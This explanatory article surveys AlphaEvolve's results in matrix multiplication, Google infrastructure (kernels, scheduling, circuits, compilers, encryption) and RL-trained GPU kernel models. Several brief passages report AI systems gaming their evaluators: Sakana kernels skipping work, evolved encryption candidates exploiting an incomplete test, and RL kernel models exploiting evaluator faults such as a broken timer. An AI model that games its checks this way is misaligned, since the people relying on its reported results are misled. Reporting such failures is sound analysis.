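| Prompt | earlier solutions only | also instructions, background and test results |
| Measures optimised | one | several |

AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can spend 100 hours evaluating each candidate. This would be impractical for a search that needed millions of samples.

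### Evolving the search program

AlphaEvolve did not write the 48-multiplication algorithm. It wrote a program that searched for multiplication algorithms, and that program found it.

The starting program used ordinary numerical optimisation, adjusting random values of u, v and w until the terms added up to roughly the tensor T. To score a version of the program, the evaluator ran it on a set of matrix sizes from many random starting points, then recorded the lowest rank it reached for each size and the share of starting points that got there. Most changes to the program don't lower the rank, so the share helps distinguish programs that reach the same one. A program that reaches 49 multiplications from one start in five is a better parent for later versions than one that does so from one start in fifty.

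The white paper prints a set of changes that took AlphaEvolve 15 successive mutations:

- It added random noise to the numbers, to the adjustments and to the target T, and sometimes replaced a number with a random value. This helps the search escape from dead ends.
- It added a penalty for numbers that are far from a whole number or a half. The weight of the penalty starts at zero and grows, so the program first looks for an approximate solution and then pushes it towards an exact one.
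- It varied some settings over the course of a run, a technique called annealing. For example, the limit on how large the numbers may grow tightens and relaxes every 2,000 steps.
- It also began from smaller values, penalised large ones, switched to a variant of the same optimiser and widened the list of settings to try.

Most of these tricks are familiar from training neural networks, and a human specialist might have tried any of them, but AlphaEvolve found a combination that worked.

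To get exact algorithms, the evaluator rounds every number to the nearest whole number or half before checking a result, so 0.4998 becomes 0.5. It can then sum the rounded terms in exact arithmetic and compare the total with T, without the kind of tolerance that caused trouble in KernelBench. The researchers also asked for near-whole numbers in the prompt, which is probably where the rounding penalty came from.

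People also chose to use complex numbers, which have the form x + yi, where i² = −1, in the white paper's starting program. This choice was important because AlphaTensor's moves used only whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it could not have expressed an algorithm containing i. The simple starting program was enough for most matrix sizes, including 4×4. For some others, the team got better results by adding its own ideas to the program before the search began.

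### Fourteen improved sizes

AlphaEvolve lowered the record for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. The last column gives the exponent for recursive use. Kauers and colleagues give the general formula for this exponent as 3 log r / log(nmp), where the algorithm multiplies an n×m matrix by an m×p matrix with r multiplications.

| Product | Previous record | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 | 2.819 |
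| 2×4 by 4×7 | 46 | 45 | 2.837 |
| 2×4 by 4×8 | 52 | 51 | 2.836 |
| 2×5 by 5×6 | 48 | 47 | 2.821 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 | 2.798 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 (complex) | 2.805 |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 75 | 74 | 2.829 |
| 3×5 by 5×6 | 70 | 68 | 2.813 |
| 3×5 by 5×7 | 82 | 80 | 2.825 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 (complex) | 2.792 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 | 2.814 |
| 4×4 by 4×7 | 87 | 85 | 2.825 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 (complex) | 2.822 |
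| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 | 2.820 |

The record of 96 multiplications for a 4×4 by 4×8 product follows from the 4×4 record of 48, since the larger product is two 4×4 products side by side. AlphaEvolve only matched the records for 3×3 matrices (23 multiplications) and 5×5 matrices (93). For every other size up to 5, it matched or beat the best known result.

Only three of the 14 algorithms have a lower exponent than Strassen's 2.807, and the 4×4 algorithm has the lowest. Alexey Smirnov's 2013 method for multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix takes 40 multiplications and has an even lower exponent, 2.774. According to Kauers and colleagues, an algorithm by Schwartz and Zwecher that splits matrices into 44×44 blocks has the lowest exponent of any exact algorithm with a starting size below 1,000.

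### 48 against 49, and who was first

According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve is the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. It also says that finding any algorithm with a rank below 49 had been an open problem for 56 years in number systems of characteristic 0, where adding 1 to itself never gives 0. These include the ordinary and complex numbers. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm doesn't count because it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, which doesn't have characteristic 0.

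The word "rank" matters too, because other methods had already used 48 multiplications or fewer. In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on this identity:

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

Each entry in a 4×4 product is a sum of four products, which form two pairs. Each pair takes one mixed multiplication, so the 16 entries need 32. The correction x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so a program can compute each correction once and reuse it. The corrections add 16 multiplications, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

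These methods can't be applied recursively to blocks. Multiplying out the right side of Winograd's identity gives y₂x₂ where the left side has x₂y₂, and the two generally differ for blocks. Winograd's method also multiplies entries of one matrix by each other, which no term of a tensor decomposition does. The white paper covers such methods in a footnote, and its claim of a 56-year record is wrong without the footnote's condition.

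Igor Kaporin's algorithm, published in November 2024, is harder to dismiss. He also searched for complex-valued solutions numerically, using nonlinear least squares. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, credit him with a "previous similar result", six months before AlphaEvolve. They also cite later work by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, who found that Kaporin's algorithm differs from AlphaEvolve's and that no change of coordinates can remove its complex numbers. So AlphaEvolve's algorithm was new, but DeepMind's claim to be first is doubtful.

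### Removing the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's original algorithm was of little use for neural networks because it uses complex numbers, while their matrices contain real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes four real multiplications, or three with a well-known trick, so one step of the algorithm on real matrices could take up to 144 block products, more than twice the schoolbook method's 64. On complex matrices, it takes 48 products, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm.

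A month after the announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, who work in Grenoble and Lille, found an equivalent algorithm without complex numbers. They started from the fact that a matrix product survives a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

$$AB = U\,(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW)\,W^{-1}$$

Applying an algorithm to the two products in brackets and undoing the change at the end gives the right answer. Incorporating U, V and W into the algorithm's own sums produces a new algorithm with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. If U contains i, for example, Strassen's method turns into a version full of complex numbers, even though it doesn't need them. The question was whether AlphaEvolve's algorithm was likewise a rewritten version of one that doesn't need complex numbers.

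There are infinitely many choices of U, V and W, so Dumas and colleagues used the algorithm's symmetries to narrow them down. These are changes of coordinates that only reorder the algorithm's 48 terms, and the team found 32 of them, all combinations of four basic ones. The symmetries split the terms into a family of 16 and a family of 32, and applying them to one term from each family produces the rest. To remove the complex numbers, the team therefore only needed coordinates in which two terms and the four basic symmetries contained no i. The U and V they found have entries of 0, ±1 and ±i, and W is the identity matrix.

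AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication algorithm by evolving a search program, and the algorithm turned out to be highly symmetric. DeepMind's team had guessed that evolving a search program works best when the solution has little symmetry, and that evolving a program to build the solution directly is better when it has a lot.

The new version uses only fractions such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. It works in any number system that allows division by 2, so it does not work modulo 2. The same technique removed the complex numbers from the 63-multiplication algorithm for 3×4 by 4×7 matrices. Dumas and colleagues report that Moran, Schwartz and Yuan confirmed both results independently.

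### From 315 additions to 204

The rational algorithm needs many more additions than Strassen's. Reading its formulas off directly takes 1,216 additions and scalings. Dumas and colleagues used software that looks for sums it can reuse and brought this down to 315. To see what the additions cost in a recursive program, let A be their number, with scalings included. Each step replaces one n×n product with 48 products of size n/4 and A additions of blocks with (n/4)² entries. At the next level there are 48 times as many sets of additions, each on blocks with a sixteenth of the entries, so the total work on additions triples. Summing over all levels, down to single numbers, gives

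$$F(n) = \left(1+\frac{A}{32}\right)n^{2.7925} - \frac{A}{32}\,n^2$$

With A = 315 additions, the leading constant is 1 + 315/(48 − 16) ≈ 10.84, where 48 is the number of products and 16 is the number of blocks. The same calculation gives 1 + 15/(7 − 4) = 6 for the Strassen–Winograd method, Winograd's rearrangement of Strassen's method that needs 15 additions instead of 18.

In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced the 315 additions and scalings to 204, which lowers the constant to 7.375. They again searched through changes of coordinates, this time for versions that need few operations. The version that needs 204 has 760 nonzero coefficients, down from 1,072. They also found a version with only 624, but it needs 230 additions and scalings. The 204-operation version needs fewer because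 more of its multiplications use a single entry of a matrix, which requires no addition, instead of a sum. Ten of its 48 multiplications take a single entry from the first matrix, ten take one from the second, and ten products go to only one entry of the result.

The 204 operations consist of 57 for each input matrix and 90 for the result. Only four are scalings, all divisions by 2. Dumas and colleagues don't claim that 204 is the minimum, and finding the shortest sequence of additions is NP-hard.

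The team reduced the constant further by using an alternative basis. The recursive algorithm forms similar sums at every level, so a program can first convert both matrices into a form in which those sums are shorter. It then runs the recursion on the converted matrices and converts the result back. The conversions account for a shrinking share of the arithmetic as the matrices grow. The converted matrices can also be larger than the originals, storing 16 blocks as 24 or 32, which leaves even fewer additions inside the recursion. The best combination has a leading constant of 5.667. The alternative-basis version of Strassen's method has a constant of 5.

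### Where the algorithm breaks even

The 48-multiplication algorithm has the lower exponent and Strassen's has the lower constant, so there is a matrix size above which the new algorithm needs fewer operations. Setting the leading terms equal gives

$$n = \left(\frac{c_{48}}{c_{49}}\right)^{1/(2.8074-2.7925)} \approx \left(\frac{c_{48}}{c_{49}}\right)^{67}$$

where c₄₈ and c₄₉ are the two leading constants. A power of 67 makes the result extremely sensitive. Raising a constant by 1% nearly doubles the break-even size.

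| 48-multiplication version | Constant | Strassen-type method | Constant | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 additions (2025) | 10.84 | Strassen–Winograd | 6 | 2×10¹⁷ |
| 204 additions (2026) | 7.375 | Strassen–Winograd | 6 | 1 million |
| 204 additions (2026) | 7.375 | 4×4 version with 49 products, 156 additions | 5.727 | 24 million |
| Alternative basis (2025) | 7 | Alternative basis | 5 | 7 billion |
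| Alternative basis (2026) | 5.667 | Alternative basis | 5 | 4,500 |

A matrix with 2×10¹⁷ rows and columns would have 4×10³⁴ entries, more than any computer could store. A matrix with a million rows and columns takes up 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. Strassen–Winograd can also be improved, as the third row shows. Merging two of its steps and removing repeated sums reduces the additions to 156, which raises the break-even size from 1 million to 24 million.

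The 4,500 in the last row is the only practical size in the table, but it is too low because it leaves out the conversions. Dumas and colleagues give the full operation count for this version, which puts the break-even size at a little over 20,000. That count is exact only for powers of 4, and the smallest power of 4 at which the new algorithm uses fewer operations is 65,536, where it saves about 2%. For a single 4×4 product, this version takes 285 operations, compared with 252 for the plain one.

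All of these sizes also assume that the program keeps splitting the matrices until it reaches single numbers, where the extra additions matter most. Practical programs stop earlier. Suppose a program splits each matrix once, into a 4×4 grid of m×m blocks, and multiplies the blocks by the schoolbook method. Compared with the 49-product version that has 156 additions, the new algorithm saves one block product, or 2m³ − m² operations, and adds 48 block additions, or 48m² operations. It uses fewer operations once m reaches 25, when the full matrices are only 100×100. By operation count, it is therefore already better at every size that matters for neural networks.

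But the algorithm saves at most one product in 49, or about 2%, however large the blocks are. AlphaTensor's rank-49 algorithms gained more than that over Strassen's method just by arranging the additions better, so how a kernel does its additions can matter more than whether it does 48 products or 49.

Operation counts also leave out the time spent moving data. On an A100 with 16-bit numbers, one block product at size 8,192 takes at least 55 microseconds. The 48 extra additions would take about 750 microseconds if a kernel did them one at a time, reading both blocks from main memory and writing the sum back. A kernel that forms many sums in one pass over the data avoids most of these reads and writes, but it needs space for the intermediate results. Dumas and colleagues list this scheduling problem as future work.

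Reducing rounding errors may require another compromise. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic present a version of the algorithm with smaller errors but more additions. Its constant was 9.875 at first and is now 9.19, which puts the break-even point with Strassen–Winograd at a matrix size of about 3 trillion. Its alternative-basis version has a constant of 5.75 and a break-even size of about 12,000, again not counting the conversions.

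Dumas and colleagues claim no measured speedup for any of these versions and leave timing experiments to future work. The white paper gives the 4×4 algorithm's multiplication count but no running times. The Gemini training speedup it reports comes from better tile sizes, not from this algorithm.

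## AlphaEvolve's speedups to Gemini training, attention and TPU circuits

DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to improve code and hardware that Google depends on every day. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper describes four of these uses: a kernel used to train Gemini, the attention step of a model that runs on GPUs, a circuit inside Google's TPU chips, and the rule that assigns work to machines in its data centres. The paper reports a reduction in training time only for the Gemini kernel, of 1%.

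### A rule for choosing tiles

Google trains Gemini with JAX, a Python library that does much the same job as PyTorch. XLA, Google's compiler, turns JAX programs into kernels automatically, but engineers who want more control write their own in Pallas, an extension of JAX. One of these kernels multiplies two matrices tile by tile. At each step it multiplies an M×N block of the first matrix by an N×P block of the second and adds the result to an M×P block of the output. Code has to choose M, N and P for each matrix shape that users pass in.

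The chip sets rough limits on the block size. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists the TPU v5e's peak rates as 197 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 820 billion bytes a second from main memory, and its fast on-chip memory as 128 megabytes. At 240 operations for every byte fetched, square blocks keep the arithmetic units busy once their sides pass roughly 480. Three such blocks of 16-bit numbers fill the fast memory when the side is about 4,600. The kernel can use any size in between, and M, N and P don't have to be equal. The best choice also depends on which shapes the matrix unit handles most efficiently, how much memory the neighbouring operations need, what other steps the kernel has absorbed, and how the compiler treats the result.

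Engineers usually choose a tile size either by timing many sizes for each matrix shape or by writing a heuristic, a rule that takes the shape and immediately returns a tile size. They have to repeat the timing whenever a researcher changes a shape. A good heuristic takes months to write because the engineer has to understand both the kernel and the chip in detail.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the Gemini kernel's existing expert-written heuristic for choosing tile sizes. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the heuristic's code, but not the kernel's arithmetic. The evaluator scored each candidate by timing the kernel on real TPUs with a range of matrix shapes.

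The answer stays correct because the same identity holds for any way of cutting up the matrices:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

Here each symbol stands for a whole block. A bad heuristic can make the kernel slow or run out of memory, but it can't produce a wrong product, although the tile size changes the order of the additions, so rounding may change the last digits. AlphaEvolve therefore couldn't gain speed by skipping work, as some of Sakana's kernels did.

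### 23% of one kernel, 1% of a training run

The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the old one, according to the white paper, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google has put the heuristic into production. A speedup of 1.23 saves 18.7% of the kernel's own time, so if that amounts to 1% of the whole run, the kernel took up 1/18.7, or about 5.3%, of training time.

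By Amdahl's law, no amount of further work on this kernel could save more than that 5.3%. The new heuristic has already taken 1 point of it, so 4.3 points remain. The estimate is rough, since the 1% may be rounded and the 23% could refer to time instead of speed:

| Meaning of "23%" | Speedup | Kernel time saved | Kernel's share of training, if the cut was exactly 1% | Share, if the cut was between 0.5% and 1.5% |
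|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% more work per second | 1.23 | 18.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% to 8.0% |
| 23% less time | 1.30 | 23.0% | 4.3% | 2.2% to 6.5% |

The speedup may also vary by matrix shape. If the average counts every shape equally, and the shapes that take the most time sped up less than the others, the kernel's share of training was larger than the table indicates.

A share of 5% is small compared with the 61% that matrix products took in the BERT layer that Ivanov and colleagues profiled. Most of Gemini's matrix multiplication presumably runs through other kernels, which either already had better tile sizes or were not part of this project.

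A one per cent saving on a $100 million training run is $1 million, and every later run that uses the kernel saves again. DeepMind also presents the speedup as a novel case of Gemini optimising its own training, since Gemini models wrote the heuristic. The feedback loop is weak, because a 100-day run finishes only one day sooner. The AlphaEvolve team calls the gains "moderate" and says that the loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

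### Automatic tuners before AlphaEvolve

Automated search for good block sizes is an old idea. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) described ATLAS, a program that tunes the standard linear-algebra routines to the processor it runs on. ATLAS generates many versions of a matrix-multiplication routine with different block sizes, times them on that processor and keeps the fastest. It was meant to let libraries keep up with new hardware without an expert rewriting them for each chip.

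ATLAS beat most compilers, but hand-written libraries were often faster. A tuner like this can only choose among the versions its generator can write, and a human expert can use tricks the generator doesn't contain. Other researchers later replaced ATLAS's search with formulas that calculate the tile size from the processor's properties, and the resulting code was nearly as fast.

Google had automatic tuners for its TPUs years before AlphaEvolve. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020) describes one for XLA that runs each kernel with every valid tile size, between 2 and 500,000 per kernel. It also searches over ways of merging operations, and it made some production models up to 25% faster than the compiler's default settings. According to *TpuGraphs* (2023), Google ran the tile-size tuner daily on its most heavily used kernels and saved about 2% of its total TPU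 computing time. By then a neural network was predicting which tile sizes were worth timing, which shortened the search about 20-fold.

The older tuner's saving of 2% of all TPU time is probably larger than the tiling result's saving of 1% of Gemini's training time, because training Gemini is only part of what the TPUs do. The older result attracted much less attention. However, its gain was measured against the compiler's defaults, while AlphaEvolve's was measured against a heuristic that experts had written for one kernel.

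ATLAS and the XLA tuner have to repeat their search for each new kernel, shape or chip. AlphaEvolve is more convenient because it searches for a rule that chooses the tile size, so a researcher can change a matrix shape and get a good tile size without waiting. But a rule can't beat a tuner that has timed every possible tile size for a given shape. The white paper compares the new heuristic only with the old one, so it's unclear how much of the 23% speedup an ordinary tuner would have found, or how far the new heuristic is from the best possible choice.

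### The attention kernel

The attention result is for inference in a single model configuration, not for training. Google chose a transformer that it runs at large scale on GPUs. Like most transformers, it uses FlashAttention, which computes attention in blocks to avoid writing the large table of token-pair scores to main memory. Google's version is a Pallas kernel surrounded by JAX code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs.

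XLA translates such a program through a series of intermediate representations, which are versions of the program with progressively more detail about the particular chip, such as the order of memory accesses. Engineers read these versions to find bugs but rarely edit them. AlphaEvolve edited them directly, for both the kernel and the code around it, with total running time as the score. The tile-size safeguard doesn't apply here, because edits at this level can change the result. The evaluator therefore compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

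AlphaEvolve made the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster and the surrounding steps 15% faster. The *AlphaEvolve* announcement gives the first figure as "up to" 32.5%, a best case, while the white paper gives it as the result for the chosen configuration. A 1.32× speedup saves 24% of the kernel's time, and a 1.15× speedup saves 13% of the time for the surrounding steps. The speedup for the whole attention module must fall between the two. If the surrounding steps took a fifth of the module's time, its speedup would be 1.28×. DeepMind has not published the speedup for the whole model, which also has other layers.

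Some programmers discussing the announcement online objected that the starting code was probably not the best available. The baseline was Google's own JAX version of FlashAttention, compiled by XLA for a GPU, whereas the best-known versions are hand-written in CUDA. The critics asked why Google had not offered its changes to the public FlashAttention code if AlphaEvolve's kernel was really better. One added that most kernels could run faster on any given GPU, because there are more combinations of kernel and chip than people are willing to tune by hand.

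The closest reply to this objection is the white paper's description of the compiler's output as "already highly optimized", but answering it would require a timing against the public CUDA version on the same GPU. The 32% speedup still saves Google money, because it improves on the code Google was actually running, even if someone else has a faster kernel. But it is weak evidence that a language model can outdo the best human kernel engineers.

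When someone recompiles the model, XLA generates the original code again, without the edits, and it generates different code for a different model or GPU. To keep the speedup, engineers have to build the changes into the compiler or save the edited code for that one case. The AlphaEvolve paper mentions building them into the compiler as a future possibility. It reports that the tiling heuristic and the scheduling rule are in production, but does not report this for the attention kernel.

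### A circuit with fewer bits

Chip designers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and a synthesis tool turns the description into logic gates. DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to try to reduce the area and power use of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit without changing what the circuit computes. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of the Verilog that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in a forthcoming chip.

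According to the white paper, however, the synthesis tools also found this improvement independently. The finished chip would probably have lost the extra bits anyway, so the rewrite saved little or no area or power. The white paper gives no figures for either. DeepMind argues that changing the source code helps because it catches the problem earlier in the design process. That benefit is small, and designers have to verify a change to the source, whereas a synthesis tool's own simplifications preserve the circuit's behaviour by design.

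The announcement, which most people read instead of the white paper, describes the circuit rewrite and its inclusion in the TPU but does not mention the synthesis tools.

### Recovering 0.7% of the fleet

The scheduling result may be the most valuable of the four, though it doesn't involve kernels. Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines, and each job needs both processor capacity and memory. A machine that runs out of one can't take more jobs, and whatever it has left of the other is called "stranded".

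For each job, Borg first lists the machines that can run it and then ranks them with a scoring function. AlphaEvolve evolved that function from the one in production. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the new score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The two fractions add up to at least 2, and they reach that minimum only when c equals m, so the rule favours machines whose free resources are in the same proportion as the job's needs. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 20 cores and 80 gigabytes free scores −2.2, one with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes scores −3, and one with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes scores −5.8. The third machine has more free memory than the second, but the job would leave it with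 2 cores and 72 gigabytes, and much of that memory might then go unused.

The function only ranks machines that Borg has already accepted, so a poor function can waste capacity but can't assign a job to a machine that can't run it. DeepMind scored the candidates in a simulator, using past records of Google's workloads, and then tested the winner on more recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced the function across all its data centres, measurements agreed with the simulator's results and showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year.

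The same machines can therefore do about 0.7% more work. The white paper doesn't explain how engineers separated the rule's effect from other changes once every data centre was using it. Still, the figure comes from the whole fleet in normal use, whereas a kernel speedup has to be extrapolated from a test. DeepMind chose the evolved function over a scheduler based on deep reinforcement learning because the function performed better and because engineers can read, debug and predict its seven lines of code.

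### How much engineering time it saved

DeepMind also claims that AlphaEvolve saves kernel engineers time. According to the white paper, it replaced "several months" of dedicated work on the tiling heuristic with days of automated experiments. The accompanying announcement describes the replaced work as "weeks of expert effort". Neither document includes the hours spent writing the evaluator, collecting the matrix shapes and checking the result, or the number of failed searches.

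In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked how much human time the results took, how many attempts the team made with different settings and how much computing they used. Without those figures, he wrote, nobody can tell how well the system works "out of the box".

Gorantala and colleagues give a partial answer for a later project, in which each search ran for up to 24 hours on 100 TPU chips. Those 2,400 chip-hours at most are cheap compared with months of an expert's salary. But the people who set up the searches were already specialists in the code, and they had to redesign the task several times before the searches produced useful results.

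### Compiler rules

Since 2025, Google's engineers have also applied AlphaEvolve to compilers. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used it to write new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for LLVM, the compiler project whose C++ library adopted AlphaDev's sorting routines. Their main test was inlining, in which a compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program faster or slower, larger or smaller, and finding the best combination of calls to inline is NP-hard, so compilers rely on such heuristics.

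In Magellan, the language model writes the logic of a rule, and a conventional tuner of the same general family as ATLAS fills in the numerical settings. This made the search much more efficient. Over 65% of attempts were invalid when the language model wrote everything itself, compared with 13% when the tuner was used.

After a day and a half, the best rule made Google's test program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's rule did. The new rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, though LLVM's also has to serve purposes other than size. On more than ten other Google programs, the average reduction was 8.79%. Google's *AlphaEvolve* review of May 2026 credits the system with compiler ideas that cut software's storage needs by "nearly 9%", probably referring to this result.

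The 8.79% reduction is measured against LLVM's standard rule, but Google was already using a neural network, trained about two years earlier, that achieved 8.52% on the same programs. The evolved rule made them only about 0.3% smaller than the network did. Its practical advantage is that developers can read and maintain it as ordinary code and don't have to build a neural network into the compiler.

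Making programs faster was harder. Chen and colleagues tested on clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, and the baseline already used profiles of earlier runs and optimisation across files. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at a rule that made clang 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule did. A week-long search with Gemini 3 Pro from the same starting point also failed to beat LLVM. Clang became faster, by 0.61%, only when Gemini 3 Pro continued from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule. Each round tried 40 settings and timing is noisy, so some of this small gain could be luck.

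XLA is the compiler most relevant to AI training, and the results there are preliminary. One task was to choose the most efficient of many equivalent versions of a computation, and AlphaEvolve's rules did 7% better than hand-designed ones on a formula for estimated cost. Another was to divide a model's work among many TPUs, using problems from a public contest that Google had organised. In slides for a compiler developers' meeting in October 2025, also titled *Magellan* (2025), the team reported that its entry ranked fourth out of 20. It had not yet tested either result in the full compiler, so neither is a measured speedup.

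### Kernels for encrypted computation

The largest AlphaEvolve speedups with a stated baseline and public code come from cryptography. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but needs 100 to 100,000 times as much computing and memory. Gorantala and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up three of its basic operations on a TPU v5e, measured against expert-written TPU code from the Jaxite and CROSS libraries.

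| Operation | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping, which refreshes an encrypted value so that computing can continue | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5 |
| Rotating the entries of an encrypted vector | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31 |
| Multiplying two encrypted vectors | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18 |

AlphaEvolve sped up bootstrapping with three changes, all of which rearrange the computation without altering the mathematics. The first unrolled a loop so that eight steps shared one copy of some parameters, which the old code had reloaded every time. This cut the time from 10 to 7.8 milliseconds. The second split one large array in two, so that the compiler could fetch part of the data while the chip was computing, and cut the time to 6.3 milliseconds.

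The last change saved the most time, bringing the main loop down to about 3.5 milliseconds. The old code converted some numbers to 8-bit integers before multiplying them, and the conversion takes time on a TPU. AlphaEvolve removed it without changing the answer, because all the numbers were between 0 and 255 and the TPU's 16-bit floating-point format can represent each of those exactly. Spotting this requires knowing both the range of the numbers in the encryption scheme and how long the conversion takes on the chip.

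Gorantala and colleagues report a speedup of 2.85 for the main loop alone, but the times they list for it, 9.4 and 3.5 milliseconds, give 2.69. Their speedup of 2.5 for the full operation matches its listed times.

The team first asked AlphaEvolve to speed up a single polynomial multiplication, but its gains there didn't speed up the whole operation. They got results only after letting it change several kernels together and scoring it on the total time. An early evaluator didn't test every entry of a small lookup table, and the team had to make the test exhaustive to stop candidates from exploiting the gap. For the final versions, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. A human then reviewed the best program before merging it.

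These speedups are much larger than those on Google's training code, probably because far fewer people have tuned encryption code for TPUs than have tuned matrix multiplication, and because TPUs were designed for neural networks. Gorantala and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve helped most where the data layout didn't suit the chip or the compiler. Vector multiplication had less of this problem and gained the least.

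### The first year and the customers' claims

By the May 2026 review, Google was describing AlphaEvolve as "a core component" of its infrastructure and using it regularly in designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said it had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that the next generation of TPUs includes it. That sounds like a bigger change than removing a few spare bits, but the review gives no area, power or speed figures and doesn't make clear whether this is a different circuit from the one with the bits removed.

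Other results in the review concern storage. AlphaEvolve took two days instead of months to find better policies for deciding which data a cache should discard. It also improved how Spanner, Google's distributed database, reorganises its files, so that Spanner writes 20% less data to storage for the same requests. None of these results has a published effect on the cost of training.

Google Cloud also offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, whose results look far more impressive than Google's own. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its models of the forces between atoms roughly four times faster to train and run. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, reported a "multi-fold" speedup in its lithography simulations.

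The review doesn't describe the baseline, hardware or test for any of these results, and Google has an interest in advertising them. They may well be true. Better code alone could double Klarna's speed if its chips had been running well below their peak, as is common. But the improvement in quality suggests that AlphaEvolve changed the model or the training method as well as the kernels, which would make the speedup a different kind from the 1% on Gemini. Either way, a company without a large team of kernel engineers has more inefficiency to remove than Google.

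### What outsiders have been able to check

Nobody outside Google appears to have checked the 23% kernel speedup, the 1% cut in training time, the attention result or the 0.7% of fleet capacity recovered. Checking them would require access to Google's code and machines. The scheduling function is in the white paper, so anyone can try it on other workloads, but the 0.7% figure depends on Google's own workloads. Davis found the infrastructure gains impressive but said he couldn't evaluate them in depth because "not enough information is given". He also noted that a programmer, Asankhaya Sharma, had released OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. It lets outsiders test the method but not the Gemini result.

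The Magellan team published its evolved inlining rules, so a compiler developer could build them into LLVM and measure their effect on public programs. The encryption kernels are the easiest to check, because each Jaxite change for bootstrapping is public in the library's code repository and anyone can rent a TPU v5e from Google to time the old and new versions. The people who measured the speedups also helped write Jaxite and CROSS, and no independent group seems to have published such a comparison yet.

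## Models and agents built to write GPU kernels, since mid-2025

AlphaEvolve and Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer search for better programs using language models, without training them further. Since mid-2025, several groups have trained models specifically to write kernels. General-purpose models are trained on little kernel code. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of The Stack, a large collection of source code used for training. Searching with general-purpose models is also expensive, at about $15 per kernel for Sakana's system.

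Kernel writing suits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because a program can grade every attempt by running the kernel, comparing its output with PyTorch's and timing it. But a model trained this way learns to score well even where the evaluator is wrong. One of these projects initially reported an average speedup of about 18x that came from a fault in the timer.

### How a model learns from its own kernels

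Kevin is a model from Cognition AI, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and Stanford University. Baronio and colleagues started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They had it write kernels, scored each one, and adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring kernels more likely. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{\text{PyTorch's running time}}{\text{the kernel's running time}}$$

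The 0.3 is a bonus for correctness. When the researchers raised it to 1, the model settled on correct but slow kernels, and when they removed it, training stalled.

The training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four kernels score 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.5, the average is 0.6 and the adjusted rewards are about −0.94, −0.94, 0.47 and 1.41. The update makes the last two kernels more likely and the others less likely. The model can therefore learn which attempts were relatively good even on a hard task where every attempt scores low.

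In a first version, the model got one try at each kernel, and its reward stopped rising after about 50 training steps. Many kernels scored 0 because of a single syntax error. The researchers therefore gave the model four attempts at each kernel, showing it the error message or the measured speedup from one attempt before it wrote the next. Its full reasoning would soon have exceeded the prompt's length limit, so it carried forward only the code, the results and a short summary of its changes.

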